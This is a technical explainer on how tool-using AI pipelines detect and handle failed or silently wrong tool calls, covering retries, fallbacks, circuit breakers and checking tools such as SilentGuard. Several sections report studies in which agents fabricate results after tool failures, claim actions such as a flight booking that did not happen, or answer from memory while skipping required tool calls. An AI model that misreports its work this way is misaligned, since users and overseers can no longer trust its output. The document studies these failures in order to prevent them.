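# Fallback branches and skipped steps in tool-using AI pipelines

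## How a tool-using pipeline runs, and where it can branch or skip

A tool-using AI pipeline is a program that divides a task into steps, gives some of them to a language model, and relies on outside services such as databases, web services and mail servers to supply data or carry out actions. Each step passes its result to the next. Outside services sometimes fail, slow down or return bad data, and the pipeline must then try again, get the result another way, continue without it, or stop. The difficult runs are those in which a step failed but the output looks the same as if every step had worked.

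### Models, harnesses and tool calls

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a database or send an email by itself. According to Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), the model can only request a tool call, and a harness has to act on the request. The harness is the code around the model that runs tool calls, applies timeouts and retries, and passes results back. The model and harness together make an agent, a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, calls tools and reads their results.

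In each turn of the loop, the harness sends the model the task, a description of the available tools and a record of the run so far. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and gives the values to pass to it. The harness runs the request, adds the result or error to the record, and calls the model again. A tool call is the request together with that result or error. The loop usually ends when the model replies without requesting a tool, or when the harness reaches a limit on the number of steps. The record is the model's only information about the run, so if the harness catches a network error and writes an empty string in its place, the model cannot distinguish the error from a tool that found nothing.

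The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives tools from different makers a common interface. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares it to USB-C, which connects many devices through one type of plug. In MCP, the application that contains the model creates a client for each outside system, and each client connects to exactly one server, which provides the tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), from the July 2026 specification, gives a weather lookup as its sample call. The client calls the tool `get_weather` with the location New York, and the server returns a line of text (72°F, partly cloudy) and the field `isError`, set to false.

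A failed tool call can return either a protocol error or a tool execution error. A protocol error indicates a problem with the request or the server, such as a malformed request or a tool that does not exist. A tool execution error indicates a problem while running the tool, such as a failure in a service it depends on or a date that is in the past. It is returned as an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and a message the model can act on. The specification recommends that clients pass execution errors to the model and leaves protocol errors to their discretion, but Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a page of documentation for the official software kit, states that the model never receives a protocol error. The model may therefore receive an error from one outage and not from another that looks the same to the user, so a builder has to find out which type of error each outage produces.

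`isError: false` means only that the server reported no failure. A tool can also declare the shape of its output, and clients should check results against that declaration. This check can confirm that the exchange-rate field holds a number, but not that the number is today's rate.

### The pipeline as a graph

A pipeline that reports a company's revenue might read last quarter's sales from a database, fetch an exchange rate, convert the total to euros, check the figure and email it to the finance director. LangChain's *Graph API*, the documentation of a framework for building agents, describes such pipelines as graphs made up of state, nodes and edges. The state is the data that all steps share. Each node is a step, written as a function that reads the state, does some work and returns updates to the state. Edges determine which node runs next. A normal edge always leads to the same node,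 while a conditional edge calls a routing function that reads the state and returns the name of the next node.

```
read sales --> fetch rate --> convert --> check --> email
                   |                        |
                   +-- no rate: ?           +-- out of range: ask a person
```

In a normal run, with invented figures, the database returns sales of $500,000 and the exchange-rate service returns 0.90 euros per dollar. The conversion step multiplies them and writes €450,000 into the state. The checking step repeats the multiplication and compares the total with the previous quarter's. If the total has moved by less than 20%, the conditional edge leads to the email step; otherwise it leads to a person, who looks at the figure before anything goes out. The run ends once the email is sent.

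None of these five steps needs a model to choose what comes next. In Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang call systems that follow predefined code paths "workflows" and systems in which the model directs its own steps "agents". The branch a run takes after a failure can likewise be fixed in code or chosen by the model, and LangChain documents both approaches. In the first, a timeout limits how long each attempt can run, a retry policy determines whether to repeat it, and once the retries run out, an error handler can update the state and send the run to another node. In the second, the node catches the error, writes it into the state and returns control to the agent, which can see the error message when it picks its next action.

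A reviewer can list fixed branches from the code before anything runs and test each one, but they cover only the failures somebody foresaw. A model can deal with an unforeseen failure, such as a service that has renamed a parameter and rejects the old name. But it can also take a branch that nobody approved, for instance by supplying an exchange rate from its training data. A model's choices also vary between runs. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks, and two runs of the same task with no fault in either ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Testing a model-chosen branch once therefore shows only one of several things the model might do. Many pipelines combine the two approaches, with code handling the retries and a model deciding what to do once they run out.

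### What can happen when the exchange-rate service is down

Suppose the sales figure has arrived and the call for the exchange rate gets no answer. The pipeline has six responses open to it.

| Response | Definition | In the revenue pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Make the same call to the same service again | Ask again after two seconds |
| Failover | Make the same call to another copy of the same service | Ask the provider's server in another region |
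| Fallback | Use a different mechanism (tool, model or data source) to get the result | Read the central bank's published rate |
| Stored rate | Reuse a result from an earlier call | Use the rate from last week's run |
| Omission | Leave the step out and carry on | Email the sales in dollars only |
| Stop | End the run and report what is missing | Email that there is no euro figure, and why |

The definitions of failover and fallback follow Jacob Gabrielson of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Strictly speaking, a stored rate is also a fallback, with the pipeline's own records as the other source. It has its own row because its weakness is typically that the rate is out of date, and because, unlike other fallbacks, it needs a time to live, which sets how long the pipeline may reuse a stored result before it must fetch a new one.

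Pipelines often chain these responses: two retries, then a failover, then the stored rate if it is less than a day old, then a stop. The order matters because the responses affect the number in the email differently. A successful retry or failover normally gives the same figure as a run without the failure, but a fallback may change it. If the central bank's rate is 0.88, the same sales come to €440,000, which is €10,000 less, and a check for swings of 20% will not flag the difference.

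Neither figure is necessarily a mistake. If the email gives €440,000 "at the central bank's rate", the finance director can decide whether the difference matters. If nobody has approved the substitute rate and neither the email nor the log mentions it, the result may be silent degradation, which is a loss of quality or coverage that the pipeline doesn't report to users, record in a log or flag to later steps. Skipping the conversion carries the same risk, since a reader who gets a dollar figure with no explanation may take it for euros.

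### Reasons for skipping a step

A skipped step is a step that does not run, and quite often nothing has failed. There are three different reasons for it.

- **The result exists already.** LangGraph, the LangChain framework described above, can store a node's result and reuse it when the same input comes round again. A run that resumes from a checkpoint, a saved record of its progress, can also pass over work it has finished. If the pipeline fetched the rate an hour ago, it may have no need to fetch it again.
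- **The condition for the step is not met.** If the database already holds the sales in euros, the routing function goes straight from reading to checking. The task did not call for a conversion, and nothing is missing.
- **Somebody, or some model, has judged the step dispensable.** The previous quarter's total is unavailable, so the check cannot run, and the pipeline sends the email anyway. A builder may have made that judgement months ago in code, or a model may make it during the run.

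All of these cases can look the same in a plain log because the skipped step has no entry, but a reviewer needs to check different things in each. If the pipeline used a stored result, the reviewer needs to check whether it is still valid and belongs to the same input. If a condition was not met, they need to check whether the routing function tested the right thing. If someone judged the step dispensable, the task is missing something it was supposed to include, and the reviewer needs to know who decided that and whether the recipient knew. Recording the reason next to the skipped step takes little effort and answers most of these questions.

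### Faults, and how a faulted run ends

Outside services are only one source of failure. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws 36 types of exception from 55 studies of agent workflows, and many of them, such as ambiguous goals and circular reasoning, don't involve tools. For tool failures, two distinctions matter most.

An explicit fault comes with a signal, such as an error code or a timeout. A silent fault returns a well-formed result that is wrong, partial or outdated. The other distinction concerns time: a transient fault may pass if the pipeline repeats the call, and a permanent fault will not. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, crossed the two distinctions to build ToolMaze, a benchmark of tasks with faults at chosen points. The revenue pipeline could meet any of the four combinations:

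| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The rate service times out once | The provider has closed the service, and every call returns an error |
| Silent | One call returns the rate for yen | The provider now quotes dollars per euro, so every call returns 1.11 |

Zhu and colleagues count a retry as the right response to a transient fault and another path as the right response to a permanent one, or a graceful end to the task if no other path exists. A pipeline cannot always follow this sound advice, because a single timeout looks the same whether the service will be back in a second or never. The first retry is partly a way of finding out. With silent faults, nothing prompts even the first retry. Kraishan found that agents treated a tool's response as a problem in 91.3% of trials when it contained an explicit error, but in 58.8% when it contained a plausible wrong value. The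 58.8% overstates how well the agents detected wrong values, since they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong.

A run that meets a fault can end in one of three ways. It can reach the correct result, perhaps by a workaround. It can fail honestly, with the agent reporting which step failed and what is missing. Or the agent can fabricate, stating as fact a result that it never obtained or that its data do not support. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) set up a fault for each of 2,100 runs by four models. They graded 45.6% of the runs as correct, 37.1% as honest failures and 17.3% as fabrications. The "honest failure" label is a little generous, as it includes runs that produced no answer.

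Some cases called "fabrication" involve no invention. In one of these runs, a truncated read returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue "across all rows" of $32,000, when the true total was $48,750. The addition was right, but the data did not support the claim that it covered every row. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) likewise traces the behaviour mostly to missing signals. Agents asserted a value they did not have, or made up a reason for withholding it, in 10–25% of cases depending on the prompt, and the outcome depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure.

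An agent's final message is poor evidence of how a run ended. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent says it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

### Why length matters

If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, all of them succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, the five steps of the revenue pipeline all succeed in about 95% of runs. Ten steps all succeed in about 90%, and fifty in about 61%. For all ten steps to succeed in 99% of runs, each step has to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

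Ten steps is an ordinary length for a run. The agents that Kaynar and colleagues tested took about 11 steps per run, and the shortest solutions to the ToolMaze tasks averaged between 5.3 and 11 tool calls, depending on task complexity.

The weak assumption here is that steps fail independently, since one network outage can take down several services at once. This matters little for ten steps that each fail 1% of the time, because the share of clean runs ranges only from 90% if failures never coincide to 99% if they always do. It matters more when estimating how much retries help. Suppose a retry rescues half of all failed steps. Each step then succeeds 99.5% of the time, and ten independent steps all succeed in about 95% of runs. But retries don't help during an outage that outlasts them.

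The multiplication includes all failed steps, whether or not anyone notices them. An explicit fault in the second step can halt the run there. If the rate service silently returns dollars per euro, the conversion step multiplies correctly but produces about €555,000, and every later step works properly on that wrong number. The 20% check would probably catch this error, but it would not catch a rate that is a month old.

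Together, the two sets of figures give a rough estimate of how often a pipeline presents a wrong answer as fact. Of 1,000 ten-step runs with a 99% success rate per step, about 904 have no failed step and 96 have at least one. If those 96 ended in the proportions that Kaynar and colleagues found, 44 would still reach the right answer, 35 would report that they had failed and 17 would present a wrong answer as fact. The finance director would receive those 17 answers in the same format as the answers from the 904 runs. The proportions will differ elsewhere, because the researchers chose the mix of faults and the four models they tested are much weaker than the strongest now in use.

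## Recognising that a service has failed

Retries, fallbacks and honest stops all depend on the harness or the model noticing a failure. In the revenue pipeline, the "no rate" branch never runs if the exchange-rate service sends a wrong number with a success code. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant agent with about 40 scheduled jobs and 4,286 unit tests. In each incident, something had failed while every automated indicator stayed green, for anywhere from 13 hours to 60 days. People discovered about 70% of these failures by reading the output and noticing something odd. Wu only included incidents with such a silent phase, so the figures don't show what share of all failures is silent.

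### What each signal catches and misses

A harness can check a result when it arrives, before any later step uses it. It has roughly six signals to go on.

| Signal | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Status code or error flag | Outages, refused logins, rejected requests | A wrong answer or an error page sent as a success |
| Timeout | A service that hangs or answers too late | A service that stops early and returns what it has |
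| Schema check | Missing fields, text in place of a number | A wrong value of the right type |
| Row count | Empty or truncated lists, if the harness knows how many rows to expect | The right number of wrong rows |
| Value range | Negative prices, a yen rate in place of a euro rate | A wrong value inside the range |
| Timestamp | Old data that carry their own date | Old data with no date, or with the date of the reply |

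A response can have more than one layer of status, and the outer layer may report success when the call has failed. HTTP, the protocol behind most web services, uses 200 for success, 400 for a bad request and 429 for too many requests. In the Model Context Protocol, a harness that reads only the outer status and not `isError` will count a tool error as a success. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) ran a detector over 53,078 recorded responses from 427 public tools, and it flagged some HTTP errors wrapped in successes. A code can also indicate the wrong kind of failure. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a vendor that answered too-frequent requests with a plain 400, as if the request itself were wrong. They slowed down and repeated every such call, because only a genuine rejection would keep coming back.

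A service that times out may still have done the work. For example, a mail server may have sent the email before the connection dropped. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, follow each action with a read-only check that returns true, false or unknown. They need "unknown" because some systems take a while to show a change, and a premature "false" would trigger a needless second attempt. A check that covers only part of the intended effect can still return true for an action that only partly succeeded.

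Schema checks depend on somebody having written a schema, which the Model Context Protocol leaves optional.

The last two signals depend on what the builder knows about the data. An allowed range of 0.7 to 1.3 euros per dollar rejects the yen rate but accepts 1.11, the inverted rate. A rule that the rate may move by at most 5% from the last accepted one rejects both, though it would also reject a true rate on the day of a currency crash. A month-old rate would probably pass either rule, so the pipeline has to check the timestamp. The Model Context Protocol has an optional field for the time of last modification. The timestamp has to be the date of the data itself, because a server that stamps every reply with the current time makes an old rate look new.

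### A sales query that returns half its rows

Suppose the revenue pipeline reads last quarter's orders from a search index split into ten partitions, called shards. The quarter had 1,200 orders worth $500,000. Five shards fail, and the index returns 600 orders worth $250,000 from the other five.

Search engines can return a success code even when part of a search has failed. According to Elastic, its maker, Elasticsearch returns partial results by default when shards fail or time out. OpenSearch's *Error Log* (2025) shows a sample response from a related search engine in which nine of ten shards succeeded. The only signs of trouble are a `timed_out` field set to true and a count of failed shards. In *Reproduce 206 Partial result*, a thread on Elastic's forum, a user expected such a response to carry the HTTP code 206 (partial content), then found that Elasticsearch documents a 200 (success).

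The truncated response passes most of the checks in the table. It has a success status and arrives before the harness's timeout, and every row has the right fields, a positive amount and a date within the quarter. The conversion step then produces €225,000 instead of €450,000. The pipeline's final check would probably stop this figure, since it sends any change of 20% or more to a person. If only one shard had failed, the total would be about €405,000, and it would go straight to the finance director because a 10% drop is below that threshold.

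Two checks at the point of arrival catch both cases:

```
reply    = search(orders, quarter="Q3")
expected = ledger.count_orders(quarter="Q3")

if reply.timed_out or reply.shards.failed > 0:
    fault("search returned partial results")
if len(reply.rows) != expected:
    fault("row count does not match the ledger")
```

The first check reads the fields that the search engine already supplies. It has to run in the harness, because many harnesses pass only the rows to the model and discard the rest of the response. The second check compares the number of rows with a count from a different system, here the accounting ledger, because a count from the same index could omit the same shards. The forum user found the missing documents in much the same way, with a process that compared Elasticsearch with a separate PostgreSQL database.

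A completeness flag may not establish whether results are missing. GitHub's search service sets `incomplete_results` to true when a query runs out of time, but its documentation notes that the results may still be complete. It is safer to treat a revenue total based on such results as unconfirmed. Elasticsearch also has a simpler remedy. With `allow_partial_search_results` set to false, it returns an error and no rows, so the fault is no longer silent.

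### The failures that users report

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, estimated how common the different faults are from public bug reports. They collected issue and pull-request threads, where users report problems and developers propose fixes, from 1,774 open-source repositories of MCP tools. After filtering they had 57,240 threads. A language model, GPT-4o, sorted them by type of failure and by persistence, and two researchers labelled a sample of 117 by hand to test its reliability. Most threads (42,411) described no failure. Another 13,824 described one whose type and persistence were both clear:

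| Failure | Permanent | Intermittent | Transient | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 9,075 | 669 | 97 | 71.2% |
| Incorrect output in a valid form | 1,733 | 155 | 1 | 13.7% |
| No response at all | 963 | 167 | 4 | 8.2% |
| Output that breaks the schema | 511 | 47 | 1 | 4.0% |
| Delayed response | 157 | 51 | 1 | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake in a valid form | 177 | 15 | 0 | 1.4% |
| All | 12,616 | 1,104 | 104 | 100% |

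An intermittent fault comes and goes in bursts. Based on the share of each failure type among the reported failures, status codes, timeouts and schema checks could together catch about 85% of them. The other 15%, which are incorrect outputs and minor mistakes, would pass all three checks.

The 91% share of permanent faults reflects which faults get reported more than how often tools fail permanently. Hardly anyone opens an issue about a timeout that clears on the second attempt, since it delays them by only a few seconds, but users do report a tool that fails every time, and developers can reproduce the problem. Iannillo and colleagues therefore treat their mix of faults as a stress test and make no claim about how often calls fail in operation. The same bias probably makes silent faults look rarer than they are, since users can only report wrong values they notice.

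The researchers then built MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and can corrupt, delay or block the results. They gave 25 tasks to two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent frameworks. Each combination ran three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs: without the injector, with the injector passing everything through unchanged, and with the injector adding faults drawn in the proportions above. A separate language model scored the results.

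Injected faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The share of runs that finished fell much less, from 95–100% without faults to 88–97% with them, depending on the model and framework, so an operator who monitored only whether runs finished would have seen a small drop. Even among runs that finished both times, the score fell from 8.26 to 3.53.

The fall in score overstates how badly the agents coped. Once MCP-Injector drew a permanent fault, it applied the fault to every later call to every tool, which left many runs with no working tool. The scoring also penalised honesty. One agent scored zero after reporting that it could not query a map tool and offering another approach.

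The agents' reasoning shows that they are weak at diagnosing failures. In the traces the researchers examined, the model typically guessed that it had a parameter wrong, then repeated the call with a small variation or tried a similar tool. It never worked out in these traces whether the fault was permanent. In one run, it called the same failing tool 12 times in a row.

The larger model coped no better with faults than the smaller one. It kept about the same share of its fault-free score and finished 91.1% of its faulted runs, against 95.6% for the smaller model, a difference that could be due to chance. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit from size, and results from two models in one family are weak evidence about much stronger models. The choice of framework seemed to matter more. Scores fell by almost a point less in LangChain than in the other two frameworks, but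 the statistical evidence is borderline, and one of those two made far more tool calls and so encountered more faults.

Some answers scored well although the agent had no tool evidence for them. This happened in 27 of the 450 runs with faults (6.0%), but also in 21 of the 450 with the fault injector idle and 16 of the 450 without it. In one case the agent did every unit conversion from memory and scored 9.8 for task fulfilment but 1.2 for tool use. Of the 27 answers in faulted runs, 17 came from agents that made no tool calls and so never encountered a fault. Checking tool results can't catch these 17 runs, but a harness can easily check whether a required call took place.

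### Requests that a service accepts and misreads

MCP-Injector did not simulate truncated or partial results, and all the faults it simulated began on the tool's side. A service can also work as built and still return results for a different query from the one the agent intended. Li and colleagues found an example in a commercial people-search service. A search for the seniority `vp` at companies of a certain size returned 28,417 people, while the same search with `vice_president` returned none. Both searches returned a success code. When they wrote the company size as `51-200` instead of `51,200`, the service returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size filter.

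Whether a wrong value produced an error depended mainly on how the service published its rules. Li and colleagues sent altered requests to services from 27 vendors. All 111 wrong values produced errors when the schema stated the permitted values or format, but 44 of 61 failed silently when only the written description did. All but one of those 111 errors came from an intermediary that checked requests against the schema before passing them on, and the researchers are affiliated with the company that runs it. The result is therefore mainly about validation, which can enforce only rules written in a form a program can read. Of 721,320 parameters in public API descriptions, 15.2% had any such rule.

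A query that returns zero rows is weak evidence that nothing matches. A harness can repeat the query without the filter, and if thousands of rows come back, the filter value may be wrong. The better fix is to list the accepted values in the schema. When one parameter's description gave a single example, 12 models chose a value that failed silently in all 88 attempts. Once the schema listed the accepted values, this happened in none of 89 attempts.

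Free public services have the same problem. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs, and 11 of them answered at least one without an error. The mistakes were of three kinds:

- **A misnamed filter.** Ten of the 15 ignored it and returned the unfiltered count. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, reported 2,921,148 records where the right answer was 4,225.
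- **A typo in a filter's value**, such as a malformed date. Three APIs dropped the filter.
- **A request for more records per page than the API allows.** Six of the 14 that the researchers could test returned fewer records and gave no error.

These figures show how services respond to such mistakes, and not how often agents make them.

### How SilentGuard detects a wrong count

A wrong count looks like any other count, so Dip and colleagues test it with further queries. Their program, SilentGuard, runs in the harness. Suppose an agent asks a catalogue how many tumour samples passed quality control. The catalogue holds 150 tumour samples, of which 90 passed. SilentGuard asks for two more counts and checks that

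N(tumour and passed) + N(tumour and not passed) = N(tumour).

A working service returns counts of 90, 60 and 150, and the first two add up to the third. A service that ignores the quality filter returns 150 all three times, so the sum fails. SilentGuard repeats this check for each condition in the query. It also rejects parameters that the API's documentation doesn't list, and it can change a filter's value to see whether the count changes. Changing the value exposed 26 of 28 ignored filters in the real APIs.

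If a result fails a check, SilentGuard repeats the call once. If the new result also fails, and the check is an exact one like the sum above, SilentGuard removes the number and accepts only a count that has passed. After two rejected answers, it reports that the count cannot be determined. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) enforces a similar rule with conditions attached to each tool. A result enters the pipeline's state only if it meets the tool's condition. Otherwise, the program tries the next suitable tool.

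In tests on seven open models with simulated faults, SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 74.0% to 1.7%, with no loss of accuracy on tasks without faults. But correct answers under faults also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%, and nearly all the remaining runs ended in "cannot be determined". The failed sum proves that the counts are inconsistent, but it can't be used to find the true count, and the faulty service returns the same wrong number every time. Dip and colleagues also tried having the harness work out the count by another route. On six new types of fault, this gave more correct answers than SilentGuard (79 against 41, out of 216), but also more wrong ones (102 against 53), and the harness had marked 49 of its wrong answers as verified.

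An agent can recover from a failure when the check gives it information it can use to correct its request. In tests on nine real APIs, researchers gave agents documentation with one wrong filter name. SilentGuard raised the share of correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%, almost entirely because it rejected the unknown name and returned the list of valid ones.

The sum check misses some faults. If the same shards are missing from every query, all three counts shrink together and the sum still holds. The check also cannot detect a filter that the agent never sent. Across the six new fault types, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

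### Why a warning is often not enough

SilentGuard takes the number away from the agent, which may seem heavy-handed when it could attach a warning. Dip and colleagues tested both, again on the seven open models with faults:

| What the agent gets | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| The count alone | 74.0% |
| The count, and permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 73.3% |
| The count, and a warning that it failed the check | 70.1% |
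| The count, the warning and the permission | 18.2% |
| No count, because SilentGuard withholds it | 1.7% |

The agents had detected the warning. Their stated confidence dropped, and 40% of the wrong answers after a warning mentioned it. They still gave the number, apparently because they treated the task as requiring one. Allowing them to abstain greatly reduced wrong answers when there was evidence of a fault, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model.

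Even with stronger models, a warning alone did not reliably prevent wrong answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of wrong answers fell from 89.4% to 11.3%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's rose slightly, from 59.0% to 63.2%. The warning-only setup also lowered accuracy on fault-free tasks from 92.1% to 71.8% across the three GPT-5.6 models. When SilentGuard withheld the count, none of the three gave more than 1.4% wrong answers.

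Whether to withhold an answer depends on how much harm a missing answer would do. If a quarter of calls were faulty, Dip and colleagues estimate that SilentGuard would answer 67% of tasks, with 3.3% of those answers wrong. An unguarded agent would answer 90%, with 24.6% wrong. For a figure that goes to a finance director, SilentGuard's lower error rate usually matters more than the answers it withholds.

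### Outcome Monitors

Exact checks require a service that can answer the extra queries. For other tools, Panthi and Abdelfattah learn rules from earlier runs that had no faults. Their Outcome Monitors record, for example, which fields are always present, which values repeat the request, which numbers are always positive and which dates come before others. A rule is used only if it held in every example and there were enough examples. For instance, the rule that a field is positive requires at least three. On difficult tasks from the ToolMaze benchmark, these rules flagged 79.6% of silent faults and 1.39% of clean results. An earlier detector that checked only the schema flagged 55% of silent faults and 18% of clean results.

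When a result breaks a rule, the monitor leaves it in place and adds a note that names the broken rule and lists tools that could redo the step. The agent can ignore the note. Across four models on 80 faulted tasks, the monitor raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1%. Most of the gain came from the list of tools. In a separate test, a note without the list did no better than no note, and restoring the list added 11.4 percentage points. On fault-free tasks the monitor made no difference overall, though false alarms led five runs to succeed and five others to fail.

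The rules cover only the kinds of error their designers anticipated. When Panthi and Abdelfattah injected faults modelled on Wu's incidents, detection fell to about 46%, and completion did not improve. The monitor caught 25 of 30 errors in structured values, such as numbers and categories, but only 6 of 27 inside plausible text. Wrong counts are even harder to detect, because a wrong count is still a positive whole number in the right field. In Dip and colleagues' tests, the learned rules fired less often in faulted runs (3.5%) than in clean ones (6.2%).

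Warnings did little for the open models in one study but more than doubled completion in the other. A difference in the tasks may explain this. More than 90% of the Outcome Monitors' notes left the agent at least two ways to recover, such as another tool, while Dip and colleagues' catalogue was the only source of the count. A warning probably helps most when the agent has another way to get the result.

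## Choosing to retry, switch to another tool, or stop

After a harness detects a failed call, the usual procedure is to retry if the fault may be temporary, stop calling a service that keeps failing, and only then choose whether to use a substitute, skip the step, or end the run. The last choice is the hardest because a substitute can hide the failure and produce a wrong answer that goes unnoticed.

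### Retrying within limits

A retry makes sense only if the same call could succeed later. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts tool errors by what an agent should do next, and a harness can use the same categories.

| Kind of error | Typical signals | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | Dropped connection, 429 (too many requests), 503 (service unavailable) | Wait, then repeat the same call |
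| Fixable | A message that names the missing or invalid value | Correct the request and call again |
| Unrecoverable | 403 (access forbidden) | Use another tool, or stop |
| Ambiguous | Missing file, 404 (not found) | Depends on the task |

Some errors don't make it clear whether to retry. Zhu and colleagues count a 404 as permanent, while Woo and colleagues treat it as ambiguous because it can also accompany temporary conditions. A timeout is normally worth a retry if the call only reads data, but a payment that timed out may have gone through, so a retry could repeat it.

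The wait should grow with each failed attempt, so that an overloaded service has time to recover. Long and Runkle (2026), in *Fault Tolerance in LangGraph*, give sample settings in which the wait after failed attempt *k* is

wait = min(128, 0.5 × 2^(*k*−1)) seconds,

that is, 0.5 seconds, then 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128. The harness also adds a random amount, called jitter. Without it, if a brief outage interrupts 1,000 runs at once, all 1,000 call the service again at the same instant half a second later.

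Retries need limits on both the number of attempts and the total time. Long and Runkle's example of a model call allows four attempts of up to 30 seconds each, so the step can take more than two minutes to fail. Attempts also multiply when several layers retry. If the service's client library, the harness and the model each try three times, one broken step produces 27 calls.

### Circuit breakers

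A retry limit protects a single run, but hundreds of runs may be calling the same broken service. A circuit breaker shared by all of them counts failures and blocks further calls when there are too many, so each run moves straight to its next option. AWS's guidance for agent builders, *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations*, ranks this as the most effective single control against cascading failures. In its example, the breaker blocks a tool after a 50% error rate in a 60-second window or five timeouts in a row. After 30 seconds it lets a test call through, and normal traffic resumes if the call succeeds.

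Suppose a service is down for ten minutes while 100 runs need it, and each run makes three attempts with a ten-second timeout. Without a circuit breaker, the runs make 300 calls and spend a combined 50 minutes waiting. With one, the service receives about 20 calls, which are the five that trip the breaker and then a test call about every 40 seconds.

A circuit breaker's thresholds need to suit the traffic. A service that gets one call a minute reaches a 100% error rate after a single failure, so the breaker should also require a minimum number of calls before it trips. The breaker counts only the failures that the harness reports to it, so if it looks only at status codes, it will never trip when an exchange-rate service returns wrong rates with a success code.

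### The order in LangGraph

LangGraph applies its timeout, retry policy and error handler in that order. A circuit breaker is not among them, so the builder has to add it. For the revenue pipeline, the whole procedure might look like this:

```
fetch_rate settings:
    timeout:        5 seconds per attempt
    retries:        3 attempts, transient errors only,
                    waits of about 0.5 s and 1 s, with jitter
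    error handler:  rate_failed

def fetch_rate(state):
    with breaker("rates"):         # fails at once if blocked
        reply = rates.get("USD", "EUR")
        check(reply)               # error flag, schema, range, date
    return {"rate": reply.rate, "source": "rates"}

def rate_failed(state, error):
    log(error)
    if bank_rate_approved:  goto fetch_bank_rate
    if euros_optional:      goto email_in_dollars
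    goto report_failure
```

If the error from a blocked service is on the list of retryable errors, the run will waste time on retries that can't succeed. The central bank's rate has its own node because LangGraph doesn't allow an error handler to have its own error handler. If the substitute call ran inside `rate_failed`, a dropped connection there would end the run without a retry.

According to LangChain, LangGraph by default retries errors from common HTTP libraries only when the status code is in the 500s. A 429 is often the clearest case for waiting and trying again, but LangGraph doesn't retry it unless the builder adds that behavior. A retry also repeats the entire node, so a node that fetches a rate and then sends an email may send the email twice.

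Before a run stops, it may need to undo changes made by earlier steps. Long and Runkle give the example of a flight booking that reserves a seat, takes payment and issues a ticket. If the ticket step fails permanently, the handler sends the run to a node that refunds the payment and releases the seat. They write that this node should also undo the failed step, because it may have taken effect. Their sample code doesn't do this. It records a failed payment as `FAILED:process_payment`, but the undo node looks for `process_payment`, so a customer whose payment went through just before the connection dropped would not get a refund.

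### Amazon's case against fallbacks

Jacob Gabrielson of AWS argues against switching to a substitute when retries run out, and reports that Amazon almost never uses fallbacks in its own services. His main evidence is an outage of Amazon's retail website around 2001.

Amazon's website had begun to show shipping speeds for every product. The supply-chain database that held the data couldn't keep up with the traffic, so the team put a cache of recent answers on each web server. If a server's cache failed, that server queried the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at around the same time. Every web server then queried the database, and the load locked it up. No pages loaded because the web servers were stuck waiting for replies. Amazon's warehouses also stopped worldwide because they depended on the same database.

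Gabrielson's argument has several premises, and the outage bears on all of them.

Fallbacks are hard to test. Switching off one cache would have shown the fallback working well, because the problem appeared only when caches on many servers failed together. Similarly, a pipeline test can easily fake an error from the exchange-rate service, but reproducing a real outage, in which other services may also be slow, is much harder.

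Fallbacks and retries both improve the odds of success without guaranteeing it, so the possibility of failure isn't much of an objection to using a fallback.

A fallback can widen an outage. This is the most serious argument against using one, though the risk depends on load. In one case, a team's fallback sent all its traffic to a database that the team already knew couldn't handle it. Without the fallback, customers would only have seen product pages with no shipping speeds. A cap on direct queries would probably have contained the damage.

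A fallback is usually worse than the normal method in some way, or it would be the normal method. Gabrielson asks why the team used a cache if the database was reliable enough without one. This is a good objection to that design but a weaker one to fallbacks in general, because a substitute that is more expensive or slightly less accurate may be a poor choice for everyday use and still be better than nothing when the normal method fails for an hour.

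Bugs in fallback code can go unnoticed for months or years because the code so rarely runs. By the time it does, the engineers who wrote it may have forgotten how it works.

The evidence for such a broad conclusion is thin. It comes from one detailed incident and one company's experience, with no count of the fallbacks that worked, since those leave no outage to write about. But the points about testing and hidden bugs don't depend on that count, and they apply to agents as much as to websites.

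Amazon prefers several alternatives to fallbacks. One is to make the main path more reliable. Another is to return the error and let the calling program handle it, usually by retrying. A third is to deliver data before it is needed. For example, Amazon sends login credentials to its cloud servers in advance, and they stay valid for hours, so a short disruption of the delivery system has no effect. The revenue pipeline could similarly download the day's exchange rate every morning. Amazon also turns fallbacks into failovers by running both sources continuously and treating them as equally valid. If a fallback is unavoidable, Gabrielson recommends exercising it as often as possible.

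### When fallback chains make sense

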